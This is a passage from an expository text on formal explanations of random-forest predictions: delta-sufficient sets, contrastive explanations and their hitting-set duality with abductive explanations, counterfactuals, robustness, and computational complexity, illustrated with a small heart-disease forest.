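In the table, "matching inputs" are inputs that have the same values as the instance for the features in the set. Unless a row refers to votes, the guarantee applies to the forest's final output, using the forest's own rule for breaking ties.

| Variant | What it guarantees | Is it minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AXp | The predicted class for all matching inputs | Not necessarily |
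| AXp | The predicted class for all matching inputs | Yes, we can't remove any feature |
| Smallest AXp | The predicted class for all matching inputs | Yes, and no other AXp has fewer features |
| Set with an outright guarantee | More votes for the predicted class than for any other | Only if we also require it |
| Set with a tie-tolerant guarantee | At least as many votes for the predicted class as for any other | Only if we also require it |
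| AXp under constraints | The predicted class for all matching inputs that are possible | Yes, given the constraints |
| Direct reason | The predicted class for all matching inputs, if more than half the trees voted for it | Not necessarily |
| Majoritary reason | The predicted class, with the same majority of trees voting for it each time | Yes for fixing those votes, but not necessarily for fixing the prediction |
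| Delta-sufficient set | The predicted class for at least a fraction delta of matching inputs | Not necessarily |

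## What is lost if the explanation only has to hold most of the time?

An abductive explanation (AXp) has to hold for every matching input. If a set of features preserves the prediction for all but one of a million matching inputs, it is not sufficient, and we have to add at least one more feature.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue that abductive explanations are often too long for people to use. They cite psychological research indicating that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five that interact. In their invented example, six conditions, including income, debt, citizenship and length of employment, together guarantee a loan applicant's approval. The conditions on income and debt alone might be enough for 98 percent of the applicants who meet them. The shorter explanation is much easier to read,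 but one in fifty of the applicants it describes would be refused.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, made this trade precise. Choose a threshold δ (delta) between 0 and 1. A set X of features is delta-sufficient for the instance v when

Pr( f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ.

The probability on the left is often called the precision of X. If δ is 1, we are back to the weak AXp.

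A probability needs a distribution over inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that the features are binary, independent and equally likely to take either value. The precision of X is then the share of inputs matching the instance on X that receive the same prediction as the instance. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* extends this definition to features with more than two values, still assumed to be independent and uniformly distributed.

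Five of the heart-disease forest's 16 kinds of patient get Yes, and we treat all 16 as equally likely. For patient P, who has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, some of the precisions are:

| Features fixed at P's values | Completions | Completions that get Yes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Arteries | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Chest pain | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
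| Chest pain, weight | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Circulation, chest pain | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Circulation, chest pain, weight | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Arteries, chest pain | 4 | 4 | 100% |

### Adding a feature can make the explanation worse

Chest pain alone has a precision of 62.5 percent. Adding P's weight of 70 lowers the precision to 50 percent, because a patient with chest pain and clear arteries gets Yes only with poor circulation and a weight above 75.

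This can't happen with a sufficient set, which is why a single deletion pass was enough to find an AXp. Suppose we run the same pass for P with δ = 0.6, trying the features in the order arteries, circulation, chest pain, weight. Without arteries, the other three features have a precision of only 50 percent, so we keep arteries. We then remove circulation, keep chest pain and remove weight, which leaves arteries and chest pain. But now we could remove arteries too, because chest pain alone has a precision of 62.5 percent. The first test failed only because weight was still fixed.

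Researchers therefore often settle for a locally minimal set, which is a delta-sufficient set that stops being delta-sufficient if we remove any one feature. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* presents a single pass of deletion as a way to find such a set. As P's case shows, we may have to repeat the pass until we can't remove any more features.

Even a locally minimal set may contain a smaller δ-sufficient set, reachable only by removing several features at once. Suppose two features can each be 1, 2 or 3, and a classifier outputs Yes if both are 1 or neither is. For the instance (1, 1), fixing both features gives a precision of 100 percent, fixing either one gives 33 percent, and fixing nothing gives 56 percent. With δ = 0.5, the full set is locally minimal even though the empty set is also δ-sufficient. Such cases seem to be rare in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic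 Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that in experiments on decision trees, 99.8 percent of the locally minimal sets computed had no smaller δ-sufficient subset.

Relaxing the guarantee can also change which features appear. With δ = 0.7, poor circulation and chest pain form a minimal delta-sufficient set for P, with a precision of 75 percent. This set includes circulation, which belongs to no AXp for P, and omits the arteries, which every AXp for P must contain. Starting the deletion from an AXp instead of the full set keeps circulation out, because the result is always a subset of that AXp. For P at this threshold, the deletion returns the AXp unchanged.

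### A weaker guarantee is harder to compute

An explanation that only has to hold most of the time is harder to check exactly. One counterexample is enough to reject a weak AXp, but checking a delta-sufficient set requires counting the completions that keep the prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ of at least one half and below 1, deciding whether an instance has a delta-sufficient set with at most k features is complete for NP^PP. Problems in this class combine a search, here over candidate sets, with a count for each candidate. Their proof concerns classifiers written as logical circuits, and later work extended the hardness to tree ensembles.

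In a relaxed version of the problem, a program may give either answer when the precision is just below δ. This makes the counting manageable, because sampling can separate the clear cases. But the search remains hard, since no polynomial-time algorithm can come reasonably close to the smallest explanation size in every case unless P = NP.

For a single decision tree, we can find an AXp, which guarantees the prediction outright, in polynomial time, but finding a minimal delta-sufficient set is NP-hard. Looser definitions make the problem easier. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) gave one that allows a polynomial-time algorithm for trees, and locally minimal sets are also quick to find.

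Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove hardness results for tree ensembles, including random forests. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal delta-sufficient set for a single prediction, even if the inputs come from a fixed data set rather than from all possible combinations. Nor can one guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size, even when the data set contains a single example.

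The problem becomes easier if we consider all patients together instead of one. Bassan and colleagues define a global version, which fixes the same features for every instance, at that instance's own values, and averages the precision over all instances. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. In the heart-disease forest, fixing chest pain gives an average precision of 76.6 percent, and fixing chest pain and weight gives 78.1 percent. Adding weight lowers the precision for three of the 16 kinds of patient, including P, but raises it by the same amount for each of five others.

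Deletion therefore does end at a minimal set in the global version. If the inputs come from a data set, it takes polynomial time for any model that classifies quickly. The resulting set is useful for deciding which measurements a forest needs in general, but it doesn't explain why P got Yes.

### Estimating the precision by sampling

For a single prediction, we can estimate the precision instead of computing it. We fix the chosen features, draw random values for the others, run the forest on each resulting input and count how often the prediction stays the same. (The explanation tool Anchor also works with sampled estimates of precision.) Izza and colleagues take the number of samples from a standard inequality by Hoeffding. To be within ε of the true precision with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to draw

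N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, that is 738 samples. The deletion procedure makes one such test per feature, so they divide α by the number of features to cover the whole run. With 13 features, each test then needs 1,251 samples, which a forest can classify almost instantly.

They tried this on random forests for 17 data sets, with a threshold of 95 percent. The table gives average numbers of features for five of them:

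| Data set | Features in the data | Features in an AXp | Features in the relaxed explanation | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 97% |
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 97% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 96% |
| COMPAS | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 97% |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 99% |

The relaxed explanations were shorter on average for every data set, with the largest reductions where the AXps were longest. Computing a relaxed explanation took between 0.13 and 6.6 seconds on average. Relaxing doesn't help with the parity data set, because its class depends on whether the number of ones among certain features is odd. Leaving any of those features free makes the answer close to random.

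The drop from 21.5 features to 2.9 is large, but precision is measured over uniformly random inputs. If a forest gives most random inputs the same class, fixing a few features, or even none, can be enough to reach the precision threshold for that class. The short explanation then mostly reflects the forest's tendency to predict that class rather than the influence of the features.

Potyka and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by accepting a reason only if the class has a probability of at least 90 percent given the reason, and if that probability is at least a tenth higher than it is without the reason.

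### From votes to arguments

The method first turns the forest into an argumentation graph, a network of statements that attack or support one another. The graph has a statement for each interval of a feature's values, each path through a tree and each class. Two intervals of the same feature attack each other because a patient, for example, has only one weight. An interval attacks every path it contradicts. A path supports the class at its leaf and attacks the other classes.

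If we accept one interval per feature, exactly one path per tree remains, and a class wins if it has more supporters than attackers. This matches the majority vote when there are two classes, but is stricter than the forest's own rule when there are more. For example, a class with four votes beats two classes with three votes each under the forest's rule, but fails this test because it has four supporters and six attackers.

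Potyka and colleagues get probabilities from a Markov network, which defines a distribution by multiplying functions called factors. Each tree has a factor that equals 1 if the chosen path fits the chosen intervals and 0 otherwise. A final factor equals 1 if the chosen class has more votes than every other class and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 if every path fits the intervals and the chosen class wins outright, and 0 otherwise. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes all untied combinations of intervals equally likely.

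The program samples these combinations, discards the ties and counts how often each class goes with the feature values of interest. Let p be the true probability of the class given those values. The estimate lies within a fraction ε of p, with probability at least 1 − α, if the number of samples with those values is at least

3 ln(2/α) / (pε²).

For p = 0.9 and ε = α = 0.05, this comes to about 4,900 samples. If we fix many features, few random samples will match all their values, so the program can hold those features constant and sample only the rest.

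The results so far are a proof of concept on three data sets. In the Iris forest, a petal length between 5.0 and 5.14 was almost sufficient for the species Virginica. Some reasons for a species held in every sample, but the researchers warn against treating these as certain, because the estimates rest on several hundred samples. Their caution is justified, since a reason that fails about 1 percent of the time could still hold in all of 300 samples.

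In the Mushroom forest, a foul odour had a precision of 99 percent for the class Poisonous. The program also looks for almost necessary conditions. For the class Edible, one such condition was having no foul odour, which held for 98 percent of the combinations that the forest classed as edible. The program drew 10,000 samples in under a minute on a laptop, but it searched only for reasons with one or two features, and many of the two-feature reasons were redundant.

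### Which inputs should count?

All of these percentages depend on the distribution. With chest pain fixed, the heart-disease forest outputs Yes if the arteries are blocked, or if circulation is poor and weight is above 75. If those three facts are independent and have probabilities a, b and c, the precision of chest pain is

a + (1 − a)bc.

With all three at one half, this gives the 62.5 percent in the table. It drops to 32.5 percent if only a tenth of patients have blocked arteries, and rises to 92.5 percent if nine tenths do. The forest and the patient are the same in all three cases, but chest pain goes from a poor explanation to one that passes a threshold of 90 percent.

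For numerical features, the precision also depends on the distribution we choose. We treated weights above and below 75 as equally likely, but if weights were spread evenly from 40 to 140, 65 percent would be above 75, and the precision would be 66 percent. Potyka and colleagues point out that their method has this problem too, because it gives every interval of a feature the same probability, however wide it is.

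Koriche and colleagues let the user favour inputs that resemble the instance. They make the probability of an input proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of yes/no features on which it differs from the instance, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the probability falls. With σ = 0, all inputs are equally likely. If we choose σ so that each free feature keeps P's value nine times out of ten, the precision of chest pain rises to 91 percent. But fixing nothing now gives 82 percent, because inputs nearly identical to P now have most of the probability, so high precision is easier to reach and less informative.

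Their explanations also replace the list of features with a weighted sum of at most k of them, which shows how strongly each feature pushes the output and in which direction. The method treats the model as a black box, so it applies to forests as well as neural networks. The error that matters to the reader is the chance that an input with the same weighted sum as the instance gets a different prediction. This is hard to compute, so they minimise the average squared gap between the sum and the model's output, suitably scaled, and prove that the chance of a different prediction is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times this gap. With four features and a scaled gap of 0.02, the bound is 3.3 percent for σ = 2, but 32 percent for the uniform distribution.

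### Explanations checked only against a data set

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to consider only recorded examples. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) study sets of feature values for which every matching example in a data set gets the same prediction. These sets have a precision of 100 percent when we draw inputs from the data set.

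They also call these sets weak abductive explanations, which is confusing because an unseen input can match such a set and still get a different prediction. Suppose a data set contains only patients P and Q and a third, healthy patient with clear arteries, good circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70. The forest gives Yes to P and Q and No to the third patient. Poor circulation is then enough to explain P's prediction, since both patients who have it get Yes. But the forest would output No for a new patient with poor circulation, clear arteries and no chest pain.

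Checking a feature set against recorded examples is fast for any classifier, because the time grows only in proportion to the number of examples times the number of features. The check never rejects a true weak AXp, since a set that works for all inputs also works for the recorded ones. Its only mistakes are accepting sets that fail on unrecorded inputs, and adding examples can only expose more of these mistakes. If the sample contains every possible input, explanations checked this way coincide with ordinary ones (*The Explanation Game*, 2025).

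Sample-based explanations can also contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues use a data set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, and assume a classifier that labels them all correctly. "Gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but according to these explanations, an input with both would have to be classified as both a mammal and a bird. True AXps for different classes can't conflict this way, because they hold for every possible input and the classifier gives each input only one class.

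They prove that no method based on a data set can always return an explanation, keep all its explanations compatible and leave out every feature that is redundant in the data. One of their remedies keeps only explanations that conflict with no others, but for the antelope it produces an explanation with 14 of the 16 features. Another trains a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on all the examples, and explains the tree instead. The antelope's explanation is then "gives milk" again, and the crow's is "has feathers and doesn't give milk". These explanations are short and compatible, but they may be wrong about the original classifier where it disagrees with the tree.

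### When the exceptions matter

Apart from shorter explanations, the best argument for relaxing the guarantee is that some exceptions don't matter. Constraints already let us exclude impossible patients and keep a strict guarantee for the rest, but a probability can also give less weight to combinations of feature values that are possible but unlikely.

The uniform distribution counts an implausible patient as much as a typical one. Suppose a forest has 13 yes/no features and we fix three. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the rest, and a 95 percent threshold allows the prediction to change in up to 51 of them. If real patients are concentrated in a few combinations, those 51 could include most of the patients the doctor will see. So 95 percent precision means the explanation holds for 95 percent of patients only if the distribution is realistic, and a realistic distribution is difficult to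 estimate for dozens of related features.

Even a realistic distribution doesn't identify the exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* criticises heuristic methods for giving loan applicants explanations that fit both approved and declined applications, arguing that these don't show why an application was declined. The same objection applies to any delta-sufficient set whose precision is below 100 percent, although for these sets we at least know, or can estimate, how often the exceptions occur. It would help to show the reader an exception along with the percentage.

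For P, poor circulation and chest pain have a precision of 75 percent, because the forest gives the same answer for three of the four completions. The exception is a patient with clear arteries and a weight of at most 75, who differs from P only in the arteries. A doctor who read the relaxed explanation would not learn that clearing P's arteries would by itself change the forest's answer.

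## Which features would have to change for the prediction to change?

Clearing P's arteries changes the forest's answer even if nothing else about P changes. A set of features that can alter the prediction in this way, while every other feature keeps its value, is a weak contrastive explanation, or weak CXp. If v is the instance and f(v) = c, a set Y of features is a weak CXp when

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c.

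A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak CXp that stops being one if we remove any of its features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues introduced this definition in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020). Ji and Darwiche call the same thing a necessary reason.

With an abductive explanation (AXp), fixing the features in the set guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation (CXp) fixes the features outside the set and requires only that some choice of values for the features in it changes the prediction. One example is therefore enough to prove that a set is a weak CXp, but proving that it isn't means ruling out every possible change to those features.

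P has two CXps, {x1} and {x3}, because clearing the arteries or removing the chest pain alone changes the prediction to No. Circulation and weight are in neither CXp, since blocked arteries and chest pain are enough for a Yes.

Adding a feature to a weak CXp gives another weak CXp, since the extra feature can keep its value. We can therefore find a CXp in a single pass, much as we found an AXp. We start with every feature free to change and try fixing each in turn, freeing it again if the remaining free features can't change the prediction. For Q, who differs from P only in weighing 80, the order x1, x2, x3, w gives the CXp {x3}, and the reverse order gives {x1, x2}.

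### Each kind of explanation determines the other

An AXp explains why the forest made its prediction, and a CXp explains why it didn't make a different one. If we know all the AXps for a prediction, we can work out all the CXps without looking at the forest again, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps and that the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets.

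The proof takes three steps.

1. **A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when its complement is not sufficient.** The complement, which contains all the features outside Y, is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on it gets class c. It fails to be sufficient if some such input gets another class, and that is the definition of a weak CXp.

2. **A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when it shares a feature with every AXp.** If Y misses some AXp, that AXp lies inside Y's complement. The complement is then sufficient, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so Y is not a weak CXp. If Y shares a feature with every AXp, its complement contains no AXp. Every sufficient set contains an AXp, so the complement is not sufficient and Y is a weak CXp. The CXps are the minimal sets of this kind, which makes them the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

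3. **A set X is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every CXp.** If X misses some CXp, we can change the prediction without touching X, so X is not sufficient. If X is not sufficient, its complement is a weak CXp by step 1 and contains a CXp, which X misses. The AXps are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.

Q's AXps are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3, w}. Chest pain, x3, is in both, so {x3} is a minimal hitting set. A hitting set without x3 needs x1 from the first AXp and either x2 or w from the second. This gives three CXps, and the votes confirm them:

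| Q's CXp | The change | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x3} | No chest pain | No | Yes | No | No, 2 to 1 |
| {x1, x2} | Clear arteries and good circulation | No | No | No | No, 3 to 0 |
| {x1, w} | Clear arteries and a weight of 70 | No | No | Yes | No, 2 to 1 |

Conversely, a set that hits all three of Q's CXps must contain x3 and either x1 or both x2 and w. The minimal such sets, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3, w}, are Q's two AXps. P's only AXp is {x1, x3}, whose minimal hitting sets are {x1} and {x3}.

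The duality also appears if we rearrange Q's complete reason, the formula that joins the AXps with "or". The formula

(x1 and x3) or (not x2 and x3 and w)

is equivalent to

x3 and (x1 or not x2) and (x1 or w).

Each part of the first version is an AXp, and each part of the second is a CXp, written as a property that Q has and would have to lose.

The theorem rests on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. A conflict is a set of components that can't all be working, given how the system behaves. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the behaviour, so it must include at least one component from every conflict. To apply this to Q, we assume that the forest does not output Yes, which contradicts Q's four feature values. An AXp is a minimal set of those values that is enough to cause the contradiction, and a CXp is a minimal set we could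 drop to remove it.

A CXp must include at least one feature from every AXp, so a single feature forms a CXp exactly when it belongs to every AXp.

For a single decision tree, CXps are also easier to list than AXps. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that all the CXps of a tree with yes/no features can be computed in polynomial time, although there may be exponentially many AXps. This is possible because any change of class must lead to a leaf of the other class. For each such leaf, we collect the conditions on its path that the instance fails, and then discard any set that contains another. Tree 3 has two leaves for No. P could reach one by having clear arteries and good circulation, and the other by having no chest pain, so the CXps for P's vote in Tree 3 are {x1, x2} and {x3}. In a forest, we would have to choose leaves in enough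 trees to change the majority and make sure one patient could reach them all. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees.

### Ties need a matching pair of definitions

The duality holds only if both kinds of explanation use the same criterion for whether the prediction is kept. For models that add up the outputs of several components, for example, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses a stricter test of sufficiency that considers the worst case for each component separately, even if two components would need different values of the same feature. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but a set may fail it only because of conflicting values that no single input could have. The complement of a set that fails therefore need not be a weak CXp.

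In a forest, the dual also depends on how the guarantee treats ties. A guarantee that class c gets more votes than any other fails if another class gets at least as many votes as c, so its dual is a set of features whose change can cause at least a tie. A guarantee that allows ties fails only if another class gets more votes than c, so its dual is a set whose change can make c lose outright.

The earlier two-tree forest shows both cases. Tree 1 votes Pos if the patient has symptom A or B, and Tree 2 votes Pos if the patient has B. This patient has both symptoms. Removing B produces a tie, removing A changes neither vote, and removing both makes Neg win 2 to 0.

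| Guarantee | Minimal sets that give it | Dual change | Minimal sets that can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | {B} | At least a tie | {B} |
| Tie-tolerant | {A} and {B} | Outright defeat | {A, B} |

Each row is a matching pair. The minimal hitting sets of {A, B}, the change that causes defeat, are {A} and {B}. But {A} is not an outright guarantee, because it only rules out a defeat. The forest's tie-breaking rule determines whether losing symptom B is enough to change the patient's diagnosis or both symptoms have to be lost.

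### A CXp does not give the new values

Q's CXp {x1, w} includes weight but doesn't show which way the weight must move. With the arteries cleared, lowering the weight from 80 to 75 changes the prediction to No, but raising it to 100 leaves the prediction at Yes because Trees 2 and 3 still vote Yes. Raising Q's weight never affects the prediction, whatever else we change, because the forest treats all weights above 75 the same.

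Every feature in a CXp has to change, because a feature that could keep its value could be left out of the CXp. A yes/no feature can change in only one way, so a CXp with only yes/no features fully describes the change. A CXp may not fully describe the change if some of its features have more than two values. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) illustrates this with a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A decision tree classifies her as susceptible to a disease.

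Susan has two CXps. One is age, because the answer would be No if she were under 55. The other is blood type and weight together. She could have any of three other blood types and be either underweight or of normal weight, which makes six ways to change both features. Only three of them alter the answer:

| New blood type | Normal weight | Underweight |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes |
| AB | No | Yes |
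| O | No | No |

A necessary reason is a CXp stated as a property of the instance. Susan's second necessary reason is "blood type A or overweight". Violating it means making both parts false. By definition, at least one violation changes the prediction, though others may not. A general necessary reason is a property for which every violation changes the prediction, as long as we alter only the features it mentions. It must also cover as many such changes as a single property can, and no property of this kind may use only some of its features.

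Susan has two general necessary reasons that involve blood type and weight:

- **"Blood type A, B or AB, or overweight."** Violating this property means having type O without being overweight, which covers the bottom row of the table.
- **"Blood type A or B, or underweight or overweight."** Violating this one means having type AB or O and a normal weight, which covers the two entries for No in the middle column.

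Together they cover all three changes that work and none of the three that don't. (A third general necessary reason is being at least 55.)

Ji and Darwiche compare the first tree with a second one that shows how much a plain CXp leaves out. The second tree also classifies Susan as susceptible, with the same AXps and CXps. But changing her blood type and weight alters its answer only if she becomes underweight and has type B or AB, and both of those changes leave the first tree's answer at Yes. So no change to blood type and weight alters both trees' answers, even though their CXps for Susan are identical.

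Even a general necessary reason only applies while the other features stay as they are. Clearing P's arteries changes the prediction to No, but if P's weight also rose to 80, the prediction would go back to Yes. A doctor who uses a CXp to predict the forest's output next year therefore has to assume that no feature outside the CXp will change. An AXp doesn't require this assumption, because its features fix the prediction whatever values the others take.

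### Counterfactual examples and their cost

A counterfactual example is a complete alternative input with a different prediction. For Q, one example is a patient with clear arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 75. It supplies the values that the CXp {x1, w} omits. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) credits the classic definition to Wachter and colleagues in 2017. That definition requires the output to change and the cost of the change to be as low as possible. Researchers also call the recommended change recourse when the original outcome was unwelcome.

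*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes the best counterfactual for a tree ensemble geometrically. The trees' cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes, each with one label, and the best counterfactual is the nearest point to the original input in any box with another label. It can be hard to find because a realistic ensemble has so many boxes.

The features that change in a counterfactual example always form a weak CXp, but not always a CXp. Suppose a lender's forest approves applicants who have an income of at least 50,000, or an income of at least 41,000 and a debt of at most 9,000. An applicant has an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000. Raising the income to 50,000 would be enough, and changing the debt alone would not, so the only CXp is {income}. But it would probably be easier to earn 1,000 more and pay off 1,000 of the debt. The set {income, debt} isn't a CXp because it contains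 {income}. An applicant who saw only the CXp would therefore miss the easier option, because a CXp keeps the set of changed features small, not the changes themselves.

Khouna (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, argues that heuristic searches for counterfactuals may also ask for far more change than necessary. Their errors can fall unevenly, so that some people get useful advice and others are told to change more than they need to. Khouna therefore computes the smallest change exactly, allowing only changes that are plausible and that the person could make. The second requirement would rule out Susan's second CXp, since nobody can change their blood type.

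If the features that a person can't change include an AXp, no change to the others will alter the prediction. Suppose P's blocked arteries and chest pain could not be treated. They form an AXp, so we could conclude, without trying any values, that no improvement in circulation or weight would change the prediction. If the fixed features contained no AXp, then by the duality some change to the others would alter the prediction, although it might be difficult or unrealistic.

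Ji and Darwiche point out that some papers use "counterfactual explanation" for a smallest CXp, while under other definitions CXps are a special case of counterfactuals. We use "counterfactual example" only for a complete input, with a value for every feature.

### Why this class and not that one?

With more than two classes, a CXp only has to move the instance from its class to any other class, but people often have a particular alternative in mind. *Why this and not that?* (2025) studies explanations for questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?", which people often ask when they expected a different outcome. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, a preprint of the duality paper, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use the term "targeted contrastive explanation" for a minimal set of features that can be changed to produce a particular class. They warn that the hitting-set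 duality applies only to basic contrastive explanations, which don't specify the new class.

For example, suppose a classifier outputs Measles if the patient has a rash, Mumps if the patient has swelling but no rash, and Flu otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the prediction is Measles. The only AXp is {rash}, and the only CXp is also {rash}, because removing the rash changes the prediction to Mumps. Changing it to Flu requires removing both symptoms, so the targeted explanation is {rash, swelling}. Its minimal hitting sets are {rash} and {swelling}, but swelling alone guarantees only that the prediction won't be Flu, not that it will be Measles.

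We can repair the duality by treating "Flu" and "not Flu" as the only two classes. The original proof then applies, and the targeted explanations for Flu are dual to the minimal sets of features that rule out Flu. Every AXp for Measles rules out Flu, but it may include more features than are needed to do so.

An older method for finding changes that lead to a target class merges all the other classes and looks for changes that take the instance out of the merged class. When a forest can put an input in several classes at once, this method misses changes that leave the target tied for first place. Ji and Darwiche instead look for any change that brings the instance into the target class, even if that class ties with another. In their tests, fewer than 1 percent of instances belonged to more than one class, so this difference should rarely matter on similar data.

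### The smallest CXp measures robustness

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest number of features we can change to alter it, which equals the size of a smallest CXp. If an input with another class differs from the instance on r features, those features form a weak CXp, so some CXp has at most r features. Conversely, if a CXp has r features, changing only those features can produce an input with another class.

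A wide margin in the vote is a poor guide to robustness, because one feature can affect many trees at once. P and Q both have a robustness of 1, even though the trees are split over P and unanimous about Q. A patient with clear arteries, good circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70 also gets a unanimous vote, for No, but has a robustness of 2. The smallest change that leads to Yes is blocked arteries and chest pain together. Two of this patient's AXps, {x3} and {x1, x2}, have no feature in common, so no single feature can hit both, and at least two features must change.

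On real data, changing one or two features is often enough to change the prediction. Ji and Darwiche trained forests of 9 to 100 trees on 19 data sets. For up to 100 predictions per data set, they computed robustness, the smallest number of features that must change to change the prediction. Average robustness ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 features across the data sets. For the ionosphere data, which has 34 features, it was 1.7, even though each prediction had on average 761 abductive and 778 contrastive explanations. On 17 of the data sets, an average of fewer than ten general necessary reasons per prediction described all the smallest changes that would alter it.

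Ignatiev and colleagues found something similar for boosted trees on six data sets covering topics such as income, lending and reoffending. CXps were usually more numerous than AXps but shorter. On the German credit data, for instance, the average prediction had 67 CXps and 59 AXps. Many CXps had only one feature, and Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may find CXps easier to interpret because they are shorter.

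Single-feature CXps can also expose a flaw in a model. In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, many of the CXps consisted of a single pixel near the edge. The generated images often had a few grey pixels there, while real ones rarely did, so the model had learned to rely on this defect. The SHAP scores also marked edge pixels as important but didn't show that changing just one of them could reverse the prediction. Over 100 random images, the smallest CXps covered about 60 of the 784 pixels, and about 40 percent of these were also among the same number of pixels with the highest SHAP scores.

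The size of a CXp depends on whether we count features or conditions. Suppose a forest splits on a patient's weight at 75 and 90. A drop from 100 to 70 changes one feature but two conditions, "above 75" and "above 90".

Smallest CXps can also be hard to compute. PyXAI's *Contrastive Reasons* page uses a forest of 100 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s and tests 29,013 conditions. With a limit of ten seconds, the library returned an approximate answer involving 57 pixels. Some of these may be redundant, so 57 is only an upper limit on how many have to change.

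A robustness of 1 means that changing one feature can change the prediction, but a slight measurement error may not be enough to do so. A weight change from 76 to 75 and one from 200 to 75 count equally, and the new value may be one that no real patient would have. To judge how fragile a prediction is in practice, we also need to know how far the feature has to move and how likely such a change is.

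## How hard is it to find these explanations?

We could check every explanation of the heart-disease forest by listing votes, because the forest distinguishes only 16 kinds of patient. With 50 yes/no features, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible inputs, which is too many to list, so we need to know whether a faster method always works.

Computer scientists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. This is polynomial time, and the problems we can solve within it form the class P. Four other classes matter here:

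- NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that we can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- DP contains the questions that join an NP question and a coNP question with "and".
- Σ₂P, at the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where we can quickly check one choice against one case.

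*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a typical NP question: are there 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other? We can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying them all.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm (P ≠ NP), but this was still unproved in December 2026.

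### One tree and many trees

In a single tree, it is easy to test whether a set of fixed features is sufficient. We discard the leaves whose paths contradict a fixed feature's value, and the set is sufficient if all the remaining leaves have the predicted class. If one of them doesn't, giving the free features values that satisfy its path produces a counterexample.

To find a counterexample in a forest, we have to choose a leaf in every tree so that a single patient can reach all of them. Take the patient with clear arteries, good circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70, who gets No. The absence of chest pain is sufficient for that answer, but we can't tell this by looking at one tree at a time. Without chest pain, Tree 1 has to vote No. Tree 2 can vote Yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75, and Tree 3 can vote Yes if circulation is good and the arteries are blocked. A patient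 would need both of those votes to get Yes by 2 to 1, which is impossible because nobody has both poor and good circulation.

A forest of a hundred trees can have a great many such clashes to resolve. Audemard and colleagues proved that testing whether a feature subset is sufficient for a forest's prediction is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because one counterexample proves that a subset is not sufficient, and running the forest on that counterexample is quick.

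### Turning a formula into a forest

Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Izza and Marques-Silva translate formulas that join n terms with "or". For each term, they build a tree that votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. Each tree is a chain of tests that outputs 0 at the first failed condition, so it is no bigger than the term. They then add n − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote 1.

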